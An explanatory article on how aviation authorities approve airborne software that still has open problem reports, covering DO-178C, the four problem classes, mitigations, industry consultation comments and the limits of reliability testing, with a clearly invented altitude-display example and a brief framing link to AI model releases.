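# Certifying avionics software with open problem reports, and what the practice suggests for AI models released with unresolved findings

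## How airborne software is approved, and why some of it ships with known problems

Airborne software is the code that runs an aircraft's flight controls, engine controllers, cockpit displays, navigation units and warning systems. Before an aircraft that depends on it can enter service, an aviation authority must find that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. It can do so while the software still has faults that everyone involved knows about. Developers write up each fault in a problem report, and some reports are usually still open at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept this on conditions set out in two closely matched documents, EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), also known as AC 20-189. Developers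 of AI models face a comparable decision when outside evaluators have reported weaknesses that are still uncorrected at release.

### Who takes part, and what the authority approves

The company asking for approval is called the applicant. For a new airliner, this is the manufacturer, which typically buys much of its electronics, including the software, from equipment suppliers, who may have suppliers of their own. The FAA divides the work into four levels, which are the item (a single piece of software or hardware), the equipment, the system, and the product (the whole aircraft, engine or propeller). The applicant is responsible for problem reporting at all four levels. This matters because the people who find a fault often don't know enough about the rest of the aircraft to judge how serious it is. A supplier's programmer may know exactly which line of code is wrong but not what the error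 would do to an aircraft in flight.

The certification authority's engineers look at only part of the evidence. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its certification staff, sampling is the primary means of checking whether software complies. The FAA can also delegate reviews to designees, people it authorises to make certain findings on its behalf. The applicant often employs these designees.

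Approval comes in three main forms:

- A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller.
- An amended or supplemental type certificate covers a change to that design, such as a new set of cockpit displays in an older aircraft.
- A Technical Standard Order (TSO) authorisation covers a piece of equipment built to a published minimum standard. Fitting that equipment to a particular aircraft takes a separate approval, so the maker may have to assess a fault without knowing where the unit will end up.

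### From failure conditions to software levels

How airborne software is approved depends on how severe the consequences of a fault could be. Engineers call these effects on the aircraft and the people in it failure conditions, and grade them in five steps. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits the average probability per flight hour of each failure condition according to its grade. The worst failure condition that a piece of software could contribute to determines its software level, from A to E.

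| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
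| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No Safety Effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, logs 90 million hours. At the top row's rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times over the life of the whole fleet. The applicant must also show that no single failure can cause the condition. The FAA treats the figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and a design that meets them may still need more evidence to show compliance.

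These numbers suit hardware better than software. Engineers can measure how often a given kind of pump wears out and fails, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Testing can't practically confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour either, because that rate means about one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. The FAA also acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can enumerate all the states the system might enter. The authorities therefore accept development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and remove errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where the consequences of a mistake are worse.

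The level is a judgement about the software as a whole, so Level A software may contain many errors that could never hurt anyone. The applicant's system safety assessment determines the level, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78* that if the assessment assigns Level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers become more likely to introduce critical errors and to miss them.

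### What DO-178C requires

Applicants usually show enough rigour by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first version dates from 1982 and the current one from December 2011. The FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but neither authority makes it compulsory. An applicant in Europe can propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

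DO-178C lists objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that the developer has met them. An applicant who uses it has to satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level and keep the records, but does not have to measure how often the software fails.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in the standard, level by level. Level E has no objectives. At Level D the developer must show, among other things, that the high-level software requirements faithfully refine what the wider system needs, and that the finished code meets those requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Level C also covers the detailed design and the source code, and requires a check that the tests have exercised every statement in the program. At Level B the tests must also exercise every decision, and someone other than the author must carry out some of the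 checks. Level A requires more independent checking and a stricter measure of test coverage.

All of this is evidence of correctness, which is different from safety. Holloway and Graydon explain that software that meets the system requirements is safe enough because a separate process is supposed to put everything needed for safety into them. A developer can follow DO-178C faithfully and still implement bad requirements perfectly. A known fault in the code is a different problem. The argument from correctness fails there, so the applicant needs some other reason to believe that the aircraft is safe.

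That reason can be hard to find when the fault lies in the process. For many of the objectives, Holloway and Graydon found no stated explanation, in DO-178C or its supporting document, of why meeting them is enough. The committee behind the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but agreed much less about why. An engineer judging the damage done by a missed objective may therefore have no written account of what that objective was meant to contribute.

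Problem reporting belongs to configuration management, the part of the work that keeps track of versions. Section 7.2.3, "Problem Reporting, Tracking, and Corrective Action", covers the process, and section 11.17 describes the reports themselves, which are one of the standard's data items. The configuration management objectives apply at every level from D to A, so even the least critical of these programs needs a working system for recording problems. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the 2011 revision spelled out what software developers should give the engineers responsible for the whole system, including problem documentation and any limitations on use.

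At the end of the project, the applicant writes the Software Accomplishment Summary (section 11.20), describing how the software complied with the plan agreed at the outset. The FAA counts this document as part of the approved design, alongside the requirements and the code. Its status entry lists the unresolved problem reports, so the authority can find the known problems in one place, provided the list is intelligible. Patmos' *How AMC/AC 20-189 Stops “Un-Accomplishment Summaries” in DO-178C or DO-254 programs*, an article by a certification consultancy, is named after summaries that had become lists of unfinished work. It describes the guidance before 2020 as inconsistent and unclear.

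### When a problem report counts as open

Under the FAA and EASA definition, a problem report can concern software that behaves incorrectly, work that departed from the approved plans and standards, or a defect in the development documents. Each report moves through four states.

Suppose a cockpit display flickers for half a second when the crew switches between two sources of altitude data. A test engineer writes up the problem, and the report is now *recorded*. It is *classified* once the team assigns it to a class according to what the problem could affect. It is *resolved* once a programmer has corrected the switching logic and a tester has confirmed that the flicker is gone. It is *closed* only after a formal review has confirmed that the resolution is effective. In the typical process EASA describes, this last step ends in a documented authorisation, such as a sign-off by the board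 that controls changes to the software.

An open problem report is any report that has not reached "closed" at the time of approval. If a flicker in a cockpit display has been fixed, but the authority approves the display the day before the board meets to review the fix, the report still counts as open. The rule is this strict because, until the review, only the team that made the fix has vouched for it. The number of open reports is therefore a poor measure of the software's condition, since it can include both faults that remain and fixes awaiting sign-off.

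A problem report counts as "resolved" once the developer has corrected the problem or fully mitigated it, so a report can be resolved and then closed with the faulty code still in place. Reviewers confirm that the problem has an effective resolution, which may lie elsewhere in the system.

### Why applicants leave problems open

Software ships with known problems in large part because changing it late takes so much work. By the end of a project, the developer has gathered a large body of evidence about one particular version of the program. If the program changes, some of that evidence no longer applies. For software that already has an approval, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, in which the developer works out what the modification affects and which checks must be repeated to show that the program still performs its intended function. A developer altering a nearly finished program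 before its first approval has much the same work to do. Good change control keeps this work manageable. Without it, Holloway and Graydon note, every defect discovered would mean repeating every stage of development.

Aircraft tests add to the work of making a late fix. The FAA requires an inspection before an official aircraft-level ground or flight test to confirm that the correct, controlled version of the software is loaded. A fix made after those tests creates a version that has not been through them, so someone has to show that the earlier results still hold or repeat the tests.

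Safety can also be a reason to defer a fix. A correction is new code, written late and often under pressure, and it has had less testing than the code around it. If a fault is well understood and its effects are slight, correcting it may be riskier than leaving it, because the correction could introduce an unknown fault. This argument also suits an applicant with a delivery date, so judging whether it is made honestly requires knowing how well the applicant understands the fault it proposes to keep.

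Other reports stay open because they don't affect what the software does. Examples include a wrong cross-reference in a design document and a review that somebody held without filling in the required form. EASA gives "pure documentary issues" as an example of what an open report may contain. Correcting one takes little work but still requires a revision and a review, so it makes sense to save such items for the next planned update.

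Leaving problems open can create more work later, when a company wants to reuse older software in a new installation. The FAA tells the company to review the open reports first. If any could affect safety in the new installation, the company needs a plan to resolve the underlying deficiencies, and it must correct related failings in its development process before it modifies or reuses the software.

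### Does an open problem have to be harmless?

Airborne software may ship with open problems that have some effect on safety, although people often summarize the practice as allowing only problems that have none. The mistake matters for anyone who wants to borrow the idea.

A Minor safety effect is tolerable. The term refers to a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. If a problem affects a function of the aircraft or equipment but is not in the most serious class, the FAA asks the applicant to describe what reduces its safety effect to Minor or No Safety Effect.

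The most serious class, "Significant", contains problems that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure condition, or that may affect compliance with the operating rules. The FAA and EASA say in the same words that the applicant should resolve a Significant problem before approval if "no sufficient mitigation or justification exists" to show that its safety effect is acceptable. Otherwise, the report may remain open. For example, an autopilot computer might issue a wrong command under some rare combination of inputs, while a separate monitor catches the command and disconnects the autopilot in time. The fault could be dangerous by itself, so the case for approval depends on the monitor.

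The applicant does not have the final say on what is sufficient, since the authority may be involved in deciding what to do about an open report. Both documents are guidance, which an applicant can decline to follow, but the regulations behind them are binding. For a large aeroplane, those regulations include limits on Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic failure conditions, which apply to the systems as installed, including any open problems.

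## Sorting open problems into four classes

The applicant has to classify each reported problem, and the class affects how closely other people will look at it. In the typical process that EASA describes, a review board assesses the consequences of leaving a Significant, Functional or Process problem open, while ordinary peer review may be enough for a Life-cycle data problem. A company with a TSO authorisation may also leave Process and Life-cycle data problems out of the report it gives to installers, unless installers need the information to get the installation approved. A problem put in too low a class can therefore miss the board's assessment or be left out of the installers' report, even if nobody meant to hide it.

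The applicant describes its classification scheme in the project's planning documents. EASA recommends classifying problems as early as practical, even provisionally, so that engineers can focus on the ones that may affect safety or function.

### What each class covers

The FAA and EASA define the classes in nearly identical words:

- **Significant:** the problem has an actual or potential effect on a function of the product, system or equipment that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure condition, or it may affect compliance with the operating rules.
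- **Functional:** the problem has an actual or potential effect on a function at any of those levels.
- **Process:** the problem is a departure from the approved process, or a weakness in the process, that cannot affect safety or function.
- **Life-cycle data:** the problem is a defect in one of the project's data items, such as a requirement, a design description, a piece of code or a test procedure, and has no link to a process failure.

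The operating rules govern how operators fly and equip their aircraft. A fault that stops a flight recorder from storing a measurement these rules require would be Significant, even if it never endangered a flight.

The "Functional" class covers problems that cause a Minor failure condition and problems that make a function misbehave with no safety effect. An applicant who wants to separate the two can create subclasses, and EASA suggests "Functional 1" for problems with a Minor effect and "Functional 2" for the rest.

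The boundary between Process and Life-cycle data depends on why the defect arose. Engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada asked how to classify faults in traceability, the links from each requirement to its code and tests. EASA answered in *Comment-Response Document 2018-09* (2020), a collection of its replies to comments on the draft guidance. An isolated missing link is a Life-cycle data problem, provided it has no potential effect on safety or function. If the link is missing because of a shortcoming in how the team develops or verifies its software, the problem belongs in Process. The difference matters because a flawed process may have produced other errors that nobody has found yet.

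The life-cycle data class covers some code problems as well as paperwork. A violation of the project's coding standard belongs there if it has no effect on any function and no process deficiency caused it. EASA does not treat the need to replace an out-of-production component as a problem report, although a company may track it in the same database.

### One problem, one class

The definitions overlap. Suppose a requirement gives the wrong speed for triggering a stall warning, so the warning comes late. The requirement is a defective data item, the error affects a function, and the late warning may lead to a Hazardous failure condition, so the problem fits three of the four definitions. The authorities therefore require each open problem to have only one class, the highest that applies. EASA lets an applicant class a missing or incorrect requirement as Life-cycle data only after confirming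 that no higher class fits.

In practice, this means asking four questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

1. Could the problem lead to a Major or worse failure condition, or affect compliance with the operating rules? If so, it is Significant.
2. Could it affect any function of the product, system or equipment? If so, it is Functional.
3. Is it a departure from the process or a weakness in it? If so, it is Process.
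4. Is it a defect in the project's data? If so, it is Life-cycle data.

Applicants may add their own classes, but these rank below the four standard ones, so they must still assign a problem to a standard class if it fits one.

The first two questions are about what the problem could do, and the applicant cannot answer no just because nothing bad has happened in testing. To class a problem below Functional, the applicant has to justify the claim that the error cannot have a safety or functional effect.

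### Problems whose effect is unknown

The Process class is only for problems that cannot affect safety or function. EASA gives a partly verified requirement as its example of a problem that applicants should not file there. Suppose an engine controller must limit fuel flow under a range of conditions, and the test team ran out of time and tested only some of them. Although the team departed from its verification plan, this is not a Process problem, because nobody knows whether the controller has a serious fault that the missing tests would have exposed.

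The applicant therefore has to assume the worse possibility and classify the problem as Significant or Functional, depending on what could happen if the software does not meet the requirement. EASA notes that this puts more emphasis on closing the gap in verification. Running the missing tests will often be the simplest way to lower the classification.

This rule is easy to overlook because the example is in EASA's supplementary guidance material, not in the main text. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), a set of comments compiled for three trade associations, asked for clearer wording in the main text. The association saw a gap between Functional and Process that faulty test procedures might fall into. EASA declined because it considered the word "potential" in the definitions, along with the supplementary material, clear enough. An engineer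 who has only the main text must therefore infer the rule from the word "potential". The FAA planned to put the example in a companion circular, AC 00-71. The FAA's draft text, printed in EASA's *NPA 2018-09* (2018), describes that circular as best practices and "not intended as guidance".

### Which mitigations count

The class depends on what a fault can do after mitigations are counted. A company must count and document every mitigation it knows of and controls. It may count a mitigation that another company controls only if it has validated the mitigation with that company and the mitigation remains acceptable under the approval in question.

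Astronautics, an equipment maker, gave an example in the consultation. A unit can be wired in several configurations, and a software fault has a Major effect in one of them but at worst a Minor effect in the others. The supplier does not decide how the aircraft is wired. If it assumed that the aircraft manufacturer would avoid the dangerous configuration, it might classify the problem as Functional, and the manufacturer might then use that configuration because nothing in the report looked alarming. Once the manufacturer has agreed in writing to avoid the configuration, the supplier can take that mitigation into account when classifying the problem. Astronautics pointed out that for equipment seeking a TSO authorisation, the mitigation might instead be recorded as a limitation on installation.

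Mitigations matter both when a problem is classified and when the applicant decides whether it may stay open, and the two steps are easy to confuse. In the autopilot fault from the previous section, a separate monitor catches the wrong command. If the company classifying the fault also controls the monitor, it counts the monitor straight away, and the fault is Functional if the monitor reduces the worst effect to Minor. The fault is Significant if another company makes the monitor and has not yet confirmed that it will catch the command, or if the effect could still be Major with the monitor working.

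A Functional problem may therefore be a dangerous fault with a good safeguard, which is why the applicant has to describe the safeguard.

### When the maker doesn't know where the equipment will go

EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum on software approval, notes that only the aircraft or engine manufacturer can assess or confirm how a fault in a supplier's unit affects the system, engine or aircraft. For example, a navigation unit that occasionally freezes may be only a nuisance if the aircraft has two other sources of position, but serious if it has none.

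Under the current guidance, if a problem might be Functional in one installation and Significant in another, any company other than the applicant for the aircraft's certificate, or for a supplemental certificate, should choose the higher class, Significant. Those applicants are exempt because they know the installation and can find out which class is right.

EASA gives engines as an example. When an authority certifies an engine by itself, a partial or complete loss of thrust counts as a Minor engine effect, but the effect on an aircraft can be much worse. A twin-engined airliner can normally continue on one engine, while a single-engined aeroplane has to come down. Both engines of a twin may also run the same faulty software and lose thrust together. An open problem that could cause a loss of thrust is Significant unless the engine manufacturer can confirm that the effect on the aircraft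 is no more than Minor. The manufacturer usually records the assumptions behind this confirmation in the engine's installation and operating instructions, so that the aircraft manufacturer can check them.

Makers of TSO equipment have less information for judging severity. They take the severity of a failure either from the TSO standard or from their own assumptions about how customers will use the unit. If the failure could be Major or worse on that basis, they classify a problem that may cause it as Significant.

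The same problem can therefore have different classes at different companies. A supplier may report it as Significant, and the aircraft manufacturer may then reclassify it as Functional after finding that a backup covers the failure. EASA and the FAA expressly allow for this. A supplier sometimes chooses "Significant" only because it could not rule out a serious effect, and EASA wants the problem to reach someone who can rule one out.

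### The numbered types that came before

Before the present classes, many companies sorted open problems into numbered types. Certification authorities had addressed open problems in a 2001 position paper, CAST-7. In 2011, EASA set out Types 0 to 3 in a proposed memorandum as one acceptable scheme. A similar set appears in a discussion paper in DO-248C, the supporting information for DO-178C. In a proposed 2013 revision of its memorandum, *Software Aspects of Certification*, EASA noted that DO-248C had clarified how to manage problem reports.

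DO-248C also has a Type 4, and the standard's example is typographical errors, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. In the table below, the meanings of Types 0 to 3 come from EASA's 2011 proposal, and the last column follows the comparison with DO-248C in EASA's current guidance material.

| Old type | Meaning | Usual class today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system can fail, with an effect on safety | Significant |
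| 1A | The system can fail, with no effect on safety but a "significant" functional consequence, such as one noticeable in the cockpit | Functional, if the worst effect is Minor; Significant, if it could be Major or worse |
| 1B | The system can fail, with no effect on safety and no "significant" functional consequence | Functional, with No Safety Effect |
| 2 | A fault that causes no failure and that the crew cannot detect | Life-cycle data |
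| 3A | A "significant" deviation from plans or standards, which could lower confidence in the software | Process, unless the deviation could create a failure or leave one undetected |
| 3B | A deviation that does not lower confidence | Life-cycle data |
| 4 | Matters such as typographical errors | An additional class, if the applicant defines one |

The old types left several things unclear, most seriously how to classify problems with Minor safety effects. A commenter named Brun argued that under EASA's earlier memorandum for electronic hardware, any safety effect made a problem Type 0, but the new guidance seemed to allow problems with a safety effect to be Type 1A. EASA acknowledged that applicants had put such problems in Type 0, 1A or even 1B, depending on how they understood the scheme. Some had also used Type 1A for problems linked to Major failure conditions. The current guidance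 puts the boundary between Minor and Major, grades that the safety assessment already uses.

The word "significant" also caused trouble. Under the 2011 proposal, the supplier and the aircraft or engine manufacturer were to agree on what counted as a significant functional consequence for each system, so Type 1A could mean different things on different projects. Types 3A and 3B were separated by whether a deviation from the plans was significant, a test the current scheme does not use. The authorities kept "significant" as the name of the highest class, which may confuse people who learned the old types.

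EASA and the FAA also decided against a separate class for problems that affect how the crew operates the aircraft, because such problems could be either Significant or Functional. An applicant can still mark them with a subclass.

Because of these changes, a company can't safely convert an old database by replacing each number with a name. For example, an old Type 2 fault becomes Functional if it turns out to have an effect at aircraft level. When Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, asked about mapping existing schemes to the new one, EASA warned that a direct conversion may not always be the best solution. A company can't use DO-248C to avoid the new definitions either, because EASA and the FAA treat it as supplemental information, not guidance.

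### What industry objected to in 2018

EASA published the draft in 2018 together with another on electronic hardware, and received 420 comments on the two from 33 organisations and individuals. According to the agency's summary, none of them expressed disagreement with the proposal. In their comments, however, several companies asked for substantial changes to the classification rules, and some of these companies got the changes they wanted.

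The biggest change concerned other companies' mitigations. In the draft, EASA proposed that a supplier should ignore any mitigation controlled by a company higher up the supply chain, including anything the crew might do, and should classify each problem by the worst effect it could foresee. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association called this a significant change from current practice and a burden on industry and authorities. It wanted both paragraphs removed, so that the companies responsible for the aircraft would judge effects on the aircraft. EASA kept the paragraphs but rewrote them to allow validated mitigations and remove the reference to the worst case. Removing that reference had a limited effect, because a supplier who can foresee an installation with a Major effect must still choose Significant.

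Rolls-Royce objected that a mitigation could justify leaving a problem open but should never change its class. Its example was a software fault that is harmless only because the hardware behaves in a certain way. If someone later changes the hardware and nobody reassesses the report, the class will be wrong. EASA replied that if mitigations didn't count, most open problems would be classed as Significant, and the most important ones would be harder to see. EASA made the applicant and the other companies involved responsible for recording the mitigations and keeping them in place.

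EASA has a good point, since a top class containing nearly everything would be of little use to a reviewer. But the danger Rolls-Royce described remains, because a report's class does not change by itself when a mitigation disappears, and someone has to remember which reports relied on it. Another commenter was also worried about faults that the crew never notices because other software compensates for them. Such faults use up some of the system's robustness, and the commenter wanted a class that would give them more weight. EASA answered that if they have no effect after mitigation and no link to a process deficiency, they are Life-cycle data problems, the lowest of the four classes. A fault in that class could therefore reduce an aircraft's safety margin.

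The manufacturers' association also wanted to limit Significant to problems that could cause a serious failure condition by themselves, leaving out those that only contribute to one. Two problems might each have a Minor effect alone but a Major effect together, and the association worried about the work of assessing combinations. That work could be substantial, since Astronautics spoke of potentially hundreds of lesser open problems in one summary report, and 200 problems make 19,900 possible pairs. EASA refused the change, pointing out that applicants already have to assess how open problems relate to one another. Engineers are unlikely to examine every pair, so they have to identify problems that could plausibly interact, such as those affecting the same function. A newly discovered problem may also raise the class of an old one.

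Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, was concerned that the draft did not address the total number of open problems, since a long list may mean that the software is immature even if each problem is harmless. EASA fully agreed with the concern but set no limit. Instead, it strengthened the guidance on managing problems earlier in the project and said that authorities could still ask for a plan to work through the backlog. It also defended its advice that companies close Life-cycle data problems on a shorter cycle, because experience had shown that such problems otherwise stay open indefinitely.

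Several commenters objected to the draft's fifth class, "Other". Rolls-Royce found the name vague, and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association could not tell what would belong there. The association had also seen companies misuse a similar class, Type 4, under the old scheme. They put code that broke the project's standards in that class, alongside typographical errors, and used the classification to justify not reviewing the code with the aircraft manufacturer's representative. EASA removed "Other". It also renamed the draft's "Documentary" class "Life-cycle data" and revised the definition, after a commenter, T. Reeve, warned that companies would treat missing or incorrect requirements as mere documentation errors.

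Reeve said that many clients also kept problems out of view by putting them in classes, such as "deferred" or "product improvement", that did not appear in their plans. An outsider would find these reports only by watching someone search for every report not yet closed. Some of the supposed improvements were requirements that the company had never finished implementing or testing. EASA answered that applicants must describe their whole scheme to the authority, that no class should be hidden, and that a requirement the company has not fully tested needs a problem report. Genuine improvements, however, are not problem reports and fall outside the scheme. The applicant's own staff usually decide first which items are improvements, and if they include an unfinished requirement, none of the classification rules will apply to it unless someone else notices.

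## Arguing that a problem may stay open

Once a problem is classified, the applicant must either fix it before approval or explain in writing why it can stay open. The FAA and EASA specify what this justification must cover, but not how to reason. A complete justification traces the problem from the software error to what the crew would see and do, then shows why the remaining effect is tolerable.

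### What the applicant has to show for each class

For every open problem, the applicant has to work out whether it limits what the equipment can do or how crews may operate it, and whether it is related to other open problems. For Significant and Functional problems, the applicant also has to find the underlying technical cause. The summary report names the affected part or process, describes the problem in terms that other companies can understand, and gives the conditions under which it occurs. The rest depends on the class:

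| Class | What the applicant has to add |
|---|---|
| Significant | The mitigations or justifications that make the safety effect acceptable, and any functional limitations or operating restrictions |
| Functional | The mitigations or justifications that reduce the safety effect to Minor or No Safety Effect, and any functional limitations or operating restrictions |
| Process | How the departure from the process might leave a development assurance objective unmet, and why the error cannot affect safety or function |
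| Life-cycle data | Why the error cannot affect safety or function |

The targets in the first two rows differ. A Significant problem may still have a Major effect after every mitigation, and the applicant then has to argue that the aircraft meets the regulations, for instance because the effect will be rare enough. The authorities expect companies to close or mitigate Significant problems before those problems reach the company at the top of the supply chain. Each one that remains needs its own justification, according to EASA's replies to industry in *CRD to NPA 2018-09*.

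The cause matters because a test reveals only a symptom. In the FAA's terms, an error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, and a failure is the inability to perform a function within specified limits. One error can produce several kinds of failure, and the tester may have seen only the mildest. An applicant who can't explain the error can't list everything that triggers it, and the rest of the argument depends on that list.

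### An invented example: the altitude that stops moving

The aircraft, the fault and all the figures in this example are invented.

A twin-engined airliner has an altitude display in front of each pilot. When a generator fails or the crew changes power sources, the electrical system switches a display to another supply, interrupting the display's power for a few hundredths of a second. During a ground test, an engineer notices that the altitude on the left display freezes for about four seconds after a switch, with no warning flag, and then jumps to the correct value.

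The software should remove the altitude and show a flag if no new data arrives for half a second, so it records when each value arrived. The brief loss of power restarts the circuit that receives the data, but not the main processor. Until the circuit is ready again, a restart routine keeps updating the stored altitude's arrival time, so the old value still passes the age check.

The team then tests this explanation by cutting the power for different lengths of time, from 1 to 200 milliseconds. The altitude freezes every time the interruption lasts between 20 and 50 milliseconds, and never otherwise. A shorter interruption does not restart the circuit, while a longer one also restarts the processor, and the crew can see the screen go blank. The team also reads the code and confirms that no other flight data passes through the faulty routine. If airspeed did, the problem report would have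 to cover that too.

The next step is to work out how the frozen display affects the crew. In level cruise, an altitude that is four seconds old is still correct. In a climb at 2,000 feet per minute, it is about 133 feet too low, and on an approach descending at 700 feet per minute, it is about 47 feet too high. The error is most dangerous on an approach in cloud, when the pilots must see the runway by a set decision height or abandon the landing. A pilot relying on the frozen display would make that decision about 47 feet too low. The aircraft's safety assessment grades an undetected wrong altitude on one display during the approach as Major, so without mitigation the problem is Significant.

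The manufacturer considers four mitigations and tests each of them:

- **A monitor that compares the two pilots' altitudes.** It gives no alert in the tests. It compares the data going into the displays, which is correct, and the error arises inside the display. The manufacturer drops it from the argument.
- **A ban on changing power sources by hand below 1,000 feet.** This prevents deliberate transfers during the approach, but not those that follow a generator failure.
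- **The other pilot's display.** It runs the same software but has a separate supply. Over 500 transfers on the left side, the right display stays up to date. By itself this is weak protection, because the pilots would have to compare the displays within four seconds.
- **A spoken callout at the decision height.** A warning computer with its own power and height data makes the announcement. On the test rig, where engineers cause each transfer with a switch, the callout always comes at the right height. In simulator trials, all 12 crews act on it and use the other display to confirm the height.

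The last two mitigations work together, since the callout tells the crew that something is wrong and the second display tells them which reading to believe. The manufacturer concludes that what remains is a slight increase in workload, which is a Minor effect. It controls both mitigations, so it can class the problem as Functional, although the display's supplier, who does not know how the aircraft is wired, reported it as Significant. The justification reads:

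| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | After a power transfer, a display can show an old altitude for up to 4 seconds with no flag |
| Cause | The restart routine gives the stored altitude a new arrival time |
| Triggering conditions | Loss of power for 20 to 50 milliseconds |
| Effect without mitigation | Altitude up to 47 feet too high on approach; Major if undetected |
| Mitigations | Independent spoken callout; correct altitude on the other display |
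| Functional limitation | Altitude unreliable on the affected side for 4 seconds after a transfer |
| Operating restriction | No manual power transfers below 1,000 feet |
| Assumption | The two displays never lose power together |
| Related open problems | None found |
| Class and remaining effect | Functional; Minor |
| Disposition | Leave open; correct in the next software release |

Now suppose the wiring drawing is wrong and both displays draw power through the same switch. After a transfer, both freeze at the same altitude. Pilots who compare them find they agree, which makes the wrong reading more convincing. The callout still comes at the right height, but it now contradicts two displays, a situation the simulator trials never covered. The safety assessment classifies the same wrong altitude on both displays as Hazardous.

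The problem is therefore Significant, even though the faulty code, its trigger and the four-second delay are the same as before. The manufacturer can't show that the remaining effect is acceptable, so it has to correct the software or rewire the displays before approval.

### Why "it rarely happens" is a weak argument

A programming error has its effect whenever its triggering conditions occur. The manufacturer might prefer to point out that the altitude froze only once in 2,000 hours of testing, but that count depends on how often the tests happened to create those conditions.

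*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why software failures look random even though a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The program receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and some of them trigger the mistake. The apparent failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that engineers cannot measure reliability in one environment and use it to predict reliability in another. An airline with older generators might see the frozen altitude far more often than the test team did.

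Engineers can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. They can't give software a similar margin because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

Even perfectly realistic testing cannot demonstrate the rates that matter most. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours, the team needs a failure-free run so long that a program with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing it:

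e^(−T × 10⁻⁹) = 0.05

T = ln(20) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. The fleet of 1,000 airliners described in the first section would log 90 million hours in 30 years, about 3% of the total. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar result by calculating how long a test would take to produce its first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examine models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. By extending the trend for six experimental programs, they estimate that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

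Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who has no prior opinion of a program, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A billion failure-free hours gives only an even chance of another billion without failure. Their figure is lower than 3 billion hours because it is for even odds rather than 95% confidence. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with strong, well-founded confidence in the program.

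*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. DO-178C is more cautious. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not provide results "in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

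Faster computers have helped less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

### When a rare trigger is a good argument

An argument from rarity can be sound if it is about the trigger and not about the software. The frozen altitude requires a power interruption of a certain length, and engineers can count those on real aircraft. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that airline records show one such interruption per 1,000 flight hours, that a flight lasts two hours, and that a wrong altitude matters for 20 seconds around the decision height. The expected rate of dangerous freezes is:

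10⁻³ × (20 / 7,200) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The allowable rate for a Major failure condition is on the order of 10⁻⁵, so with separate power supplies the manufacturer could defend leaving the fault open even without the callout. The problem would still be Significant, because its rarity doesn't make the effect less severe. It would also use more than a quarter of the rate allowed for all causes of the condition combined. If both displays freeze together, the allowable rate is on the order of 10⁻⁷, and the calculated rate is about 28 times that.

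The calculation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's knowledge of the trigger. The team must have found the cause of the fault and shown that nothing else triggers it. The trigger's frequency must come from aircraft like those that will carry the software. The trigger must be no more likely at the dangerous moment than at other times. If crews routinely start an extra generator during the descent, power transfers will cluster near landing, and an average over the whole flight will understate how likely they are then.

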